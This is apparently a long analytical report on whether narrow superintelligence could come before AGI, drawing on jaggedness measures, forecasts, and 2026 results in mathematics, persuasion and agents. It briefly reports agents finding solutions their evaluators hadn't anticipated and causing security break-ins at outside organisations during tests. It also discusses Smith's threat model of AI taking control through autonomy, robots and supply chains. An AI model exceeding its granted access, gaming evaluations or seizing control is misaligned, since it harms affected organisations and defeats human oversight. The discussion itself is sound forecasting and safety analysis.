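Few people dispute the first step. Even Genewein and colleagues, who put AGI before superintelligence, accept that real systems may have jagged abilities and that progress may be jagged too. The second step depends on the definition of AGI. One serious weakness could delay AGI for years under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, while the definition in OpenAI's Charter allows for weaknesses.

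The third step of the argument is the easiest to doubt. If a project has ten tasks and AI is superhuman at nine of them, people can do the tenth, as they do now, but then their speed limits how fast the project can go.

Unevenness alone also doesn't settle the order. For each skill, let *x* be AI's level divided by the human level, so that AI matches people when *x* = 1. AGI arrives when the smallest *x* reaches 1. Let *k* be the value of *x* at which AI is far better than the best humans. Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense arrives when the smallest *x* reaches *k*, and since *k* is more than 1, that can't happen before AGI. Narrow superintelligence arrives when the largest *x* among the important skills reaches *k*. It comes before AGI only if

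largest *x* > *k* when smallest *x* = 1

The argument holds only if AI's lead in its best skill is bigger than the margin that counts as superintelligent. Someone who sets that margin low will find the argument obviously true, but someone who sets it high may find it false for the same AI.

### Five skills with different starting points

In this invented example, AI has five skills, each with its own time horizon. AI matches people at a skill when that skill's horizon reaches 160 hours, about a month of work. Each horizon doubles every four months.

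| Skill | Horizon now | Month in which it reaches 160 hours | Horizon in month 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8 hours | 17 | 32 times the human bar |
| Mathematics | 4 hours | 21 | 16 times |
| Choosing experiments | 2 hours | 25 | 8 times |
| Negotiating | 1 hour | 29 | 4 times |
| Learning an unfamiliar job | 15 minutes | 37 | equal to the bar |

When the AI's coding passes the bar in month 17, it can manage only five hours of work at an unfamiliar job. It becomes AGI in month 37. If "far better" means ten times the bar, its coding reaches that level in month 31, before AGI, but if it means 100 times the bar, its coding reaches that level in month 44, after AGI.

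An AI with a long horizon would be superhuman only if it also did the work better than a good engineer, or much faster. Thirty-two times the bar is about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work, and a good engineer can keep a project going that long.

Suppose that AI takes over AI research as soon as it has the necessary skills, and that every horizon then doubles monthly.

| Skills that research requires | AI takes over research | AI becomes AGI | Time between |
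|---|---|---|---|
| Coding only | month 17 | month 22 | 5 months |
| Coding, mathematics and choosing experiments | month 25 | month 28 | 3 months |
| All five | month 37 | month 37 | none |

If research requires only coding, the 20-month gap shrinks to five months. The order of events stays the same, because all five skills speed up together and coding keeps its 32-fold lead. Anyone who expects AI to improve explosively should therefore expect a short period of narrow superintelligence, perhaps too short to plan around. If research requires all five skills, AI can't take it over early, so progress doesn't speed up before AGI.

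The least realistic assumption is that all the skills improve at the same rate. If the horizon for unfamiliar jobs doubled every eight months instead of every four, AGI would take more than six years without help from automated research. By then, the coding horizon would be about 20,000 times the bar if its trend continued.

AI may improve faster at some skills than others because their results are easier to check. Genewein and colleagues warn that AI's improvement could stall without a fast, reliable way to score superhuman work, which nobody yet has for intelligence in general. A computer can often check work in coding and mathematics, but not in negotiation, so AI could keep improving at coding and mathematics long after it had stalled at negotiation.

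### The skill that arrives last

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks AI lags most in fluid intelligence, the ability to work out unfamiliar problems. Current models make up for this with crystallised intelligence, broad knowledge and well-practised methods. The two go together in people, who have limited time and memory for learning. An AI can train for far longer and remember far more, so it can do very well at familiar kinds of problem while remaining weak at new ones. Greenblatt thinks simple comparisons with people often overestimate AI for this reason.

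Greenblatt expects AI to be extremely superhuman in most fields by the time it matches people in general fluid intelligence. This version of the argument, in which one skill lags behind the others, is mainly about what AI will be like when it becomes AGI. He also expects AI to automate its own research and development before then, and to exceed people at everything between three months and four years afterwards.

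How long the lag lasts depends on its cause. Greenblatt thinks AI needs far more examples than a person does to learn something. AI may also lack relevant practice. Models learn to predict text and then to solve short problems, so a task that requires days of learning and adapting is unlike anything in their training. If lack of practice is the main cause, companies could train models on longer tasks, and AI's weakest skill could catch up before its best ones got much further ahead.

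People also seem to need some practice. Students who have only written short essays often struggle with their first long research project. But they usually manage after one or two such projects, which suggests that practice doesn't fully explain the difference.

### AI research before other work

In the AI Futures Project's sequence of milestones, a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) comes before top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) and helps to build it. In this research-first version of the argument, AI needs to be superhuman at only one job before AGI, which is improving AI.

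AI companies know AI research and development better than any other job, and they gain the most from automating it. Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could take off, told 80,000 Hours that by the time AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks in the wider economy, it may already do 40% or 50% of those in AI research and development. So AI could be speeding up its own progress well before it has much effect on most industries.

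Davidson's figures show research ahead partway through automation, but the argument requires research to be fully automated first. The second half of a researcher's tasks could be harder to automate than the second half of an accountant's. If so, AI could be ahead in research for years and still fully automate accounting sooner.

Cotra told Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, that the time between the automation of AI research and uncontrollably powerful superintelligence could be a year or less. She considers that window important because people would have to use it to redirect enormous amounts of AI labour from making AI smarter to keeping it under control and defending against cyberattacks and biological threats. If research ability and general ability arrived together, there would be no such window.

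The research-first version can look circular. If the AIs that take over research are still bad at learning and rely on methods people have already invented, it isn't obvious how they would discover the method that makes AI good at learning. A company could automate everything its researchers now do, but that work might not lead to AGI.

The usual reply is that AI research seldom depends on brilliant insights. Researchers mostly list the obvious things to try next and then try them, and AI may be able to do that without much fluid intelligence. If one step did require deeper thought, the best human researchers could concentrate on it while AI did their routine work. This fairly describes much recent progress, but nobody knows whether AGI requires a discovery that isn't among the obvious things to try, and the reply is weaker if it does.

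### Control of the world without all-round superiority

Noah Smith, an economics blogger, goes further than Greenblatt or the AI Futures Project. In March 2026 he argued in *Superintelligence is already here, today*, a post on his blog Noahpinion, that existing AI is superintelligent.

He starts by noting that computers already had superhuman memory and speed before language models existed. In the 1970s mathematicians used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem by checking more cases than any person could have. But computers couldn't handle language or concepts, and were poor at recognising patterns. Language models can do these things at roughly human level. An AI with both sets of abilities can read a whole scientific literature in minutes and be an expert in every subject at once.

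Smith thinks AI may never become much better than people at taste, intuition and judgement, because people may already be close to the limit of what is possible. His example is Terence Tao, who is extraordinary at mathematics but presumably no better than other clever people at choosing a place for lunch. If Smith is right about that limit, AI's abilities will remain permanently uneven, and superintelligence in Bostrom's sense may never arrive.

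He argues that this wouldn't matter for control of the planet. Chimpanzees have better working memory than people, and rabbits can tell sounds apart more finely, but people took over the world anyway. He bets that AI could do the same to people today if it had three things:

- permanent autonomy and long-term memory
- highly capable robots
- automation of the whole chain of production behind AI.

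Smith admits he may be wrong about today, but doubts he will still be wrong in three or four years. He suggests that people who don't want to hand over control restrict one or more of the three.

AI would need many more abilities than it has now to meet these conditions. An AI that ran the whole chain of production without people, including mines, chip factories and power stations, would have most of the abilities in any definition of AGI, even if it still did some everyday tasks badly. So Smith has a good case that AI could take control before it is better than people at *everything*, but a much weaker case that it could do so long before AGI.

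Similarly, his comparison with animals shows that a species can dominate without having every ability, but not which abilities are optional. Humans came to dominate without a rabbit's hearing, but they could hardly have done so without learning from experience, which current AI does badly.

### Many AIs acting as one

A group can also be far more capable than any of its members. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence: more computing power, new kinds of algorithm, recursive self-improvement, and cooperation among many AIs. On the last route, no single AI has to be a genius, because millions of copies of a human-level system could divide up a problem as the staff of a research institute do.

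Groups of AIs would have advantages that human organisations lack. Genewein and colleagues cite a rough estimate that the number of AIs could grow 25-fold a year, which would turn 1,000 AI researchers into 625,000 in two years. The AIs could copy one another's experience directly. An AI chief executive could, almost literally, talk to every employee, so the organisation would need fewer layers of management.

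The members of these groups are already AGIs, so this route doesn't by itself lead to superintelligence before AGI. That would require a group of narrower AIs. Suppose one is superhuman at coding, another at chemistry and a third at negotiation, and each is hopeless at the other two skills. A group that sends every task to the right member is superhuman at all three.

Pooling works in this example because the members have different weaknesses. Systems trained in similar ways tend to share weaknesses. If none of them can learn from experience, adding a million more won't obviously help. They could partly make up for that inability by leaving notes, tools and worked solutions for one another. Genewein and colleagues compare this to human culture, which has let each generation start from what the last one wrote down.

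They also acknowledge that nobody knows how far copies of one model can benefit from specialising. When groups of AIs outperform single ones today, it is often because they work in parallel. This fits Naam's finding that extra agents help most with easy or divisible work.

Whether such a group comes before AGI also depends on whether it counts as one mind or many. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in a podcast interview that if a handful of companies each ran a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, about ten minds would decide almost everything. He was discussing whose values would govern the world, but counting many copies as one mind matters here too. A group that beats people at virtually everything is both an AGI and a superintelligence if it counts as one mind. If its members count separately, the world could contain a superintelligent group and no AGI.

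### What the definitions allow

Superintelligence before AGI is a contradiction under Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and under the one Genewein and colleagues use. They also consider a stricter definition, under which an AI is superintelligent if it performs virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of people. Even one important skill at which people were still better could then be enough to rule out superintelligence.

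A defender of the argument can reply by claiming only that narrow superintelligence comes before AGI. This gives up the unqualified term "superintelligence" but keeps nearly all of the argument's substance, much of which Genewein and colleagues accept. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks. They also think that AI below the level of AGI may speed up AI research, and that weak forms of recursive self-improvement are arguably under way. So at least one of their routes from AGI to superintelligence can begin before AGI.

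A narrow definition of superintelligence can be too easy to meet, since even a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic. Smith's claim that superintelligence has arrived is open to this objection, because the superhuman parts of his example are mostly speed, memory and breadth. He can fairly answer that these became far more useful once AI could handle language. But the claim would mean more if AI were superhuman at a whole job, such as running a research programme.

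A definition of AGI can also be too hard to meet because it includes an uninteresting requirement, such as the model-car test in Metaculus' question about the first general AI system. Anyone who says that superintelligence will come before AGI needs to name the ability that will still be missing and explain why it matters.

Definitions based on economic value have a different problem, because the value of work changes as AI improves. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, point out that when AI makes some tasks cheap, people move to tasks it can't do. Suppose coding accounts for a tenth of what companies spend on labour, and AI then makes it almost free. Coding's share of the spending falls to almost nothing, and the share that goes to work people still do better rises. An AI could therefore have an enormous effect on the economy and still not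 do "most economically valuable work", because the tasks it took over would have lost most of their economic value.

These objections don't affect Greenblatt's lagging-skill version, which doesn't put full superintelligence before AGI. They also don't defeat the research-first version if it claims only narrow superintelligence. Smith's claim about control doesn't depend on the term "superintelligence" or "AGI". The objections are a bigger problem for the collective version, because its defenders have to count the group as one mind to call it superintelligent, but as many minds when asked whether it is an AGI.

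### If the weakest skill matters most

The missing ability may be the one that matters most for research. The most likely candidate is continual learning, which means getting steadily better at a job by doing it. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that current methods aren't enough for AGI. Their list of what is missing includes continual learning, a much larger working memory and the ability to make sound decisions in situations that change as the AI acts. They regard all three as extensions of current methods, and many researchers are already trying to build them.

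Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, which Steve Newman wrote in the GPT-4 era, gives a reason to expect the last skills AI gains to be the important ones. Difficult projects have several levels of planning, and skill at each level multiplies the effect of skill at the others. If a weak programmer's plan has twice as many steps as it needs, and each step takes twice as long as it should, the project takes four times as long. With a factor of two at each of five levels, it would take 32 times as long. Newman therefore thought that complex, novel tasks might be the last that AI became able to do, and that they would have the largest impact once it could.

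He also noticed that computers' lead over people shrinks as tasks become more open-ended. The lead was vast in multiplication, large but limited in chess, and nonexistent in software engineering when he was writing. Coding agents have improved enormously since then, so the software example is out of date, but the pattern could still hold for research. If it does, AI's lead will be largest in less open-ended skills, where a large lead is least useful.

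Another possible limit, which Genewein and colleagues call the "abstraction barrier", would affect AI's best skills as well as its worst. AI that learns mainly from human writing may be unable to form concepts that people haven't already formed. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on the usual amount of text, but with only the science that existed before Newton. They think such a model would be very unlikely to work out general relativity, since it would have neither calculus nor the concept of universal gravitation. AI with this limit might be superhuman only in speed and memory. It would still be "superintelligence" as Smith uses the word, but perhaps couldn't invent a new kind of AI.

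Steven Byrnes is more pessimistic about current methods. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he says he expects superintelligence to come from a very different kind of AI, which he calls "brain-like AGI", rather than from larger language models. If he is right, today's uneven AI isn't an early stage of superintelligence, and extrapolating from its progress won't predict when superintelligence will arrive.

A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* objected that the success of language models is the only reason anyone expects superintelligence soon. The reader argued that language models would presumably have to surpass human researchers, perhaps by a lot, before they could invent a better kind of AI, which is the research-first version again. If language models can't invent it, the reader saw no compelling reason to expect it within five or ten years, since neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its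 main algorithm.

Greenblatt's version is more striking if AI lacks an ability that AGI needs, because AI's other skills keep improving while researchers look for it. The first system with that ability would also have encyclopedic knowledge, great speed and a huge working memory, so AGI and something close to superintelligence could arrive almost together. The change would probably be less abrupt, because the first version of a new technique often works badly. OpenAI reportedly had a prototype of its reasoning models in late 2023, about a year before the public could use one.

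The research-first version of the argument holds only if AI can do research without the missing ability, or if companies find a good enough substitute for it. METR's finding that AI at Anthropic still mainly assisted researchers doesn't settle whether either condition is met. Either the AI was still a little too weak at skills that are improving quickly, or it lacked something that more of the same training won't supply. Only the first explanation fits a SAR in 2027.

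Smith already concedes part of the point by including long-term memory among his conditions. Having more AIs in a group doesn't help if they all lack the same ability, unless shared notes turn out to be an adequate way to learn.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor object to inferring an AI's impact from its abilities. In their essay on why AGI is not a milestone, they imagine an AI with the same design as OpenAI's o3 model but far more competent, which always finds the right web page and can download and run programs. Language models themselves play chess moderately well at best, but this AI would be superhuman at chess because it would download a chess engine. It would arguably be AGI, but it would still fail badly at many real tasks, partly because it couldn't learn new skills from experience.

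In this case uneven abilities lead to the opposite of what Smith expects. The system meets some definitions of AGI but has no dramatic effect on the world.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability, which is a property of the system itself, from its power, which also depends on how people deploy it, such as whether it can spend money, sign contracts or operate machines without approval. They therefore reject the idea that AI will reach a critical level of capability beyond which people can't control it. They also doubt that any country could keep a decisive lead, because hundreds of thousands of people have the relevant skills, mostly in private companies, and knowledge moves quickly between countries.

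The distinction is sound, but it protects less than they suggest. AI can obtain access that nobody meant to give it. Genewein and colleagues note that when ordinary approaches failed, groups of agents have repeatedly coordinated to look for solutions their evaluators hadn't anticipated. People also have strong reasons to grant access, since human approval is slow and expensive and a competitor may not wait for it. And if knowledge spreads as fast as Narayanan and Kapoor think, restrictions on autonomy or robots work only if everyone who can build such an AI follows them.

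This objection weakens Smith's version most, because his conditions are largely about power. He argues that AI could take control once people had given it autonomy, robots and its own supply chain. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree with that and still disagree with him about whether people will give AI those things. A group of AIs running its own companies would depend on similar permissions. Greenblatt's claim is only about abilities, so the distinction between ability and power doesn't affect it, but it leaves open who would be in charge when AI gained the last of those abilities.

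The research-first version is the least affected, because an AI company already owns the chips and code that an AI researcher would need. If a SAR arrived in 2027, it would have access to both immediately.

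## What current systems show: superhuman skills, remaining gaps and agents at work

In November 2026, AI helped to prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics. The same month, METR reported that when it asked leading models to design new evaluations of AI, none of the results were useful. This pattern fits the argument that AI will surpass people at important work before it matches them at everything. Whether the evidence supports the argument depends on how one measures unevenness, and on how much of each success came from the model rather than the software, computing power and people around it.

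### Measuring jaggedness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure how uneven a model's abilities are. (This is Dan Altman of Google DeepMind, not the head of OpenAI.) The first step is to choose a list of abilities. A list of cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, needs only ten to twenty entries and suits definitions of AGI, but a model that does well on it may not do well at real work. Practical skills such as coding are easier to relate to jobs, but there are far too many, about 14,000 in one European catalogue. Researchers could also list the tasks for which people already use AI, but that list would always be out of date.

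The next step is to compare the model with people on each task:

*z* = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

A *z* of 2 means the model is two standard deviations better than the average person. Morris and colleagues suggest limiting *z* to between −3 and 3, so that no single extreme result has too much influence. The full set of values is the model's jaggedness profile, and their standard deviation is its jaggedness index. A model with the same *z* at everything has an index of 0, whether it is better or worse than the average person.

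They work through an example with a mathematics competition, the AIME, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

| | AIME 2025, out of 15 | ARC-AGI-1 | Average *z* | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 64.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 (*z* = 1.99) | 41% (*z* = −1.02) | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 (*z* = 2.29) | 75% (*z* = 0.47) | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than about 98% of AIME entrants but worse than about 85% of people on the puzzles. Its successor was above average on both, and the index fell because the weaker skill had improved more. Morris and colleagues offer this only as an illustration of the method. Two tasks are too few to describe a model, and the two human averages come from very different groups, since the AIME is a selective competition.

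Any index like this one can also fall only because its tests have a maximum score. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have *z* values of 2.50 and 1.57, and an index of 0.47. The index would have halved again, even though the model's real abilities could have become more uneven.

The cap on *z* has a similar effect. The AI Futures Project's superintelligent AI researcher would be about nine standard deviations above the median researcher, but the index would count only three of them. So the index reveals weaknesses well, but it can't show whether AI is far enough ahead in its best skills to count as a narrow superintelligence.

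### What the jaggedness paper says about AGI

Morris and colleagues treat the level of AGI as a floor, set by how well a model does across all skills, with spikes of higher ability above it. They think a very uneven AI with the right spikes could transform society long before its floor reaches AGI.

On one view, AI's impact depends on its strongest abilities only once its weakest ones are good enough, which weakens the argument for superintelligence before AGI. If the weakest abilities stay at "Emerging", the lowest of Google DeepMind's five levels, even exceptional abilities in other areas probably won't have much effect, because nearly all useful work takes some memory and planning. Raising the weakest abilities to "Competent", the level of a typical skilled adult, might be enough.

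Uneven abilities also affect what AI does to jobs. Morris and colleagues expect AI with very uneven abilities to work alongside people, who do the parts it can't. AI with more even abilities might have little effect until it became cheaper than human labour, and then replace people quickly.

They acknowledge that jaggedness may be temporary, since a sufficiently advanced AI might be able to teach itself whatever it lacks. That would fit the previous section's forecast of a short period of narrow superintelligence followed by rapid progress in everything else.

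### From FrontierMath to open problems

FrontierMath's hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Epoch AI later corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, leaving 43 in Tier 4. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September, then solved the one problem no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from slightly different sets, but the corrections can't explain a rise from 5% to nearly 100%.

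Open problems are a better test of superhuman skill because they have no answer to copy and no maximum score. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, a language model's first success on a fairly famous open problem came on 20 May 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results. Understanding AI counts 706, while Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) counts 377.

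The most important claims of the autumn have passed very different checks.

| Claim | Who made it | Checks so far |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations can break down (September) | OpenAI's agents | OpenAI's own computer-checked version; mathematicians believe the proof is correct |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis (October) | OpenAI's AI | Number theorists have worked through the proof |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Levent Alpöge with Claude | Independent experts have certified the computer-checked proof |
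| Stronger Navier–Stokes result (November) | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster | None from outside the team |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Alessandro Maria Masullo, without AI | Mathematicians are still working through a 900-page draft |

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, which is about the zeta function, in 1859. The points where this function equals zero determine how far the number of primes strays from the best simple estimate. Riemann thought that all these points, apart from a well-understood set, have a real part of exactly ½. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* notes that many published results assume he was right.

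Anthropic reported in August that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had found a smaller new result. On 20 November Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with an internal version of Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. According to Understanding AI, that is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

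A day later, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

- Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and got the same file.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
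- Several proof checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, so a hidden flaw in Lean is unlikely to have let one through. The certificate covers only the original hypothesis, but International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge also claims to have proved a broader version, the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions.

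The proof surprised forecasters. Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI, and superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would fall by the end of 2026. (The seven Millennium problems, which include this one and Navier–Stokes, each carry a $1 million prize.)

Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude's work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Claude then supplied key steps, including some beyond his expertise. He warned that his own summary of those parts "might make zero sense". Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that experts agree about the summary, and that this result, unlike other recent ones from AI, seems to have required the expertise of its human guide.

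### Navier–Stokes and the cost of a proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that smooth motion in these equations can break down in finite time. The company credits the proof to an internal AI system.

International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that OpenAI first set small groups of agents to work on easier, related problems, then put about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes itself for 88 hours. During that run, the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens (pieces of words). Another model took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean. The main run comes to 880,000 agent-hours, equivalent to 440 years of full-time work for one person.

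People were also close to a solution. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the mathematician Martin Hairer says everyone agreed that this would be the next Millennium problem to be solved. OpenAI started work after hearing rumours that Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved a related problem. So the proof is better evidence that AI works fast than that it can do something mathematicians can't.

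The November paper by Alpöge and Buckmaster is harder to assess. Their claim is stronger than OpenAI's, but the argument relies on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released when they posted the paper.

### Superhuman at proofs, with help from a checker

An unreliable model can still produce a correct proof if a separate checker rejects its mistakes. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a valid proof on each attempt. In 10,000 independent attempts, it would find about ten on average, and the chance of finding none is less than one in 20,000. The proof checker Lean can then identify the valid ones. Without a checker, the ten or so correct proofs would be mixed in with roughly 9,990 wrong ones.

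Where a program can check the results, companies can use more computing power to make more attempts. This explains much of the contrast between AI's proofs and its mistakes in ordinary work. A proof found after many attempts is still valid, but it doesn't show that a single answer from the same model is trustworthy.

It is less clear whether AI can form new ideas. Tao said in March that proving the Riemann hypothesis would take either a new type of mathematics or an unexpected connection between existing areas. The proof of the *quasi*-Riemann hypothesis relies on an unexpected connection of this kind. This weaker version says that the zeros stay a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can lie, and it has most of the full hypothesis's consequences. Alexander Dunn, some of whose techniques the proof uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine.

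This weakly supports the "abstraction barrier", the worry that AI trained on human writing can't form concepts people haven't already formed. But if recombining old concepts can settle problems of this size, the barrier would matter less than it seemed to. Nobody yet understands the full Riemann proof well enough to know whether it contains a new idea.

The mathematician Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken them in perhaps the hardest kind of human thought. Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, doesn't regard the proof as mathematics. She compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering. Her objection is reasonable if the purpose of mathematics is understanding, but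 a narrow superintelligence only has to prove the result.

There is good evidence of narrow superintelligence in finding proofs, with two qualifications. If Masullo's proof holds up, at least one person could solve the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Companies also publicise their successes, so outsiders can't calculate how often AI fails on problems of this difficulty.

The evidence doesn't cover all of mathematics, which includes choosing problems, building theories and explaining results. The 166-page Navier–Stokes manuscript is so hard to read that, as Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR, it "doesn't teach us much" in its present form.

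### Persuasion

Persuasion is a useful test because no program can check it the way Lean checks a proof. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

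The donations make the study more convincing than a survey in which people only report changing their minds. The study also counts against the view that AI becomes superhuman only at mathematics and code. As in those fields, though, researchers can check results quickly, because they can see soon after each conversation whether the persuasion worked.

Being three times as effective as a professional is a large lead, but the best fundraiser might also be three times as effective as a typical one. A debate or a request for money is also much shorter than a difficult negotiation, which may depend on trust that takes months to build. The study therefore supports superhuman skill at some kinds of persuasion, but one preprint is weak evidence for calling that superintelligence.

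### Which gaps have closed

In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner observes that models keep improving but also keep failing at things, often in confusing ways. The specific failures change quickly, so any list of what AI can't do needs a date. In 2025, visual puzzles were a standard example of such a failure. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzle test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41%, well below the human average, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 98% by early 2026.

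The Foundation released a harder test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. Each task is a small interactive game without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and goal by experimenting. People can solve every game. By some counts, the best AI score went from almost nothing to nearly perfect in six months.

| Model | Date | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% |
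| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard software | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, software with OpenAI's features | September 2026 | 99.9% |

The last two rows describe the same model on the same day and differ only in the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. The second harness let GPT-6 Astra use OpenAI's features for managing its context, the information available to the model as it works.

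The Foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, which is right for ranking them because the standard harness gives none of them special help. The 99.9% figure is at least as relevant to what AI can do, since a company can run its model with whatever software works best. Morris and colleagues also distinguish models from whole systems, and recommend measuring jaggedness for both.

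The difference between the scores shows that better handling of information was enough to remove almost all the remaining failures, so most of them can't have come from an inability to work out the rules. This supports the idea that notes and other software could partly make up for a missing ability to learn. But a game is short. Someone who has done a job for a year has learned far more than would fit in a set of notes, and much of it is hard to write down.

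### Computer use, and work that takes months

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether AI can complete tasks by operating ordinary computer programs as a person does. Its results depend heavily on whether a partly finished task earns any credit. In a hypothetical task with ten required steps, an AI that completes nine would earn nothing unless the scoring counts partial work.

| Chance of success at each step | Average score with partial credit | Average score for complete tasks only |
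|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

The first AI looks nearly as good as the last when partial credit is given, but it fails to complete about two-thirds of tasks. Partial credit better shows how much work an agent saves when someone is there to finish the job, while counting only completed tasks shows whether the agent can work unsupervised. The bottom row also shows how a gap can seem to close suddenly, since an improvement of nine percentage points at each step turns an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

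Learning from experience remains a much larger gap. A language model's internal settings normally stay fixed while it works, and neither saving notes nor retraining the model has yet been shown to replace continual learning.

Long, messy work is difficult for AI partly for that reason and partly because nobody can check it quickly. *Understanding AI* suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A wedding involves dozens of people with conflicting wishes and suppliers who change their minds, and no program can reject a bad plan before the day. Open-ended research is difficult in the same way. In the two projects in the test by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' engineering was not enough to satisfy the papers' authors.

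### Agents at work without AGI

AI can do large amounts of work before it closes these gaps. Agents ported Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs, in 11 days. (Porting software means rewriting it to work in a different language or environment.) One engineer supervised the port, which came to 535,496 lines of code.

That is nearly 49,000 lines a day. To read them all, the engineer would have had to read about 80 lines a minute for ten hours a day, so the supervision must have relied mostly on automatic tests, the agents' own checks or reading samples.

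A port suits AI unusually well because the old program shows what the new one has to do. The agents don't have to decide what to build, and they can compare the two versions. The work is too large for one person to do in 11 days, but a good team could do it with more time. Here AI changes how people do an important job, while one person still sets the goal and takes responsibility for the result, much as Morris and colleagues expect of uneven AI.

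Agents also caused security incidents in 2026, including break-ins at outside organisations during tests by OpenAI and Anthropic. An AI evidently doesn't have to meet a definition of AGI to do harm its developers did not intend.

No AI had met an agreed threshold for AGI by then, partly because researchers had not agreed on one. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) point out that there is no clear framework for measuring progress towards it, and suggest comparing AI with people on each of a set of cognitive abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a similar approach and requires AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. An AI that proves theorems but can't learn an unfamiliar job would fail on versatility. OpenAI's definition, which counts "most economically valuable work", is easier to argue about, but one engineer's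 success with a port falls far short of showing that AI can do most such work.

### How much of the success belongs to the model

Each of the most impressive results depended on more than a model.

| Result | Software around the model | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | A system for running about 10,000 agents together, and Lean | OpenAI chose the problem and had agents try easier ones first |
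| Riemann hypothesis | Lean and Mathlib | Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work |
| GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | OpenAI's context-management features | The test's designers set the tasks |
| Port of Bun | Tools for agents, and the original program to compare against | One engineer supervised, and others had written the original |

These results still count, because human achievements also depend on tools and colleagues. But the kind of help matters, because different kinds have different limits. A company can copy software for almost nothing and buy more computing power, but it can't copy a person such as Alpöge. Where success depends on a person's judgment, that person's time limits how much the AI can do.

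It is still unclear whether AI's judgment is good enough for research on AI itself. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis supports the view that it is, and Understanding AI notes that making models more capable takes mathematical optimisation that seems similar. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work which found that a shortage of engineering effort holds back much machine-learning research, so an AI that is superhuman only at coding could still speed it up. They add that the gain depends on whether AI's strengths match the bottlenecks.

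AI research is only partly like proving theorems in Lean. An agent can check a proof in Lean as often as its budget allows, and the result is definitive. Testing a new training method may require a large training run, and the results may still be ambiguous. Making thousands of attempts and keeping the few that succeed is therefore much more expensive in AI research, so researchers have to choose well which experiments to run.

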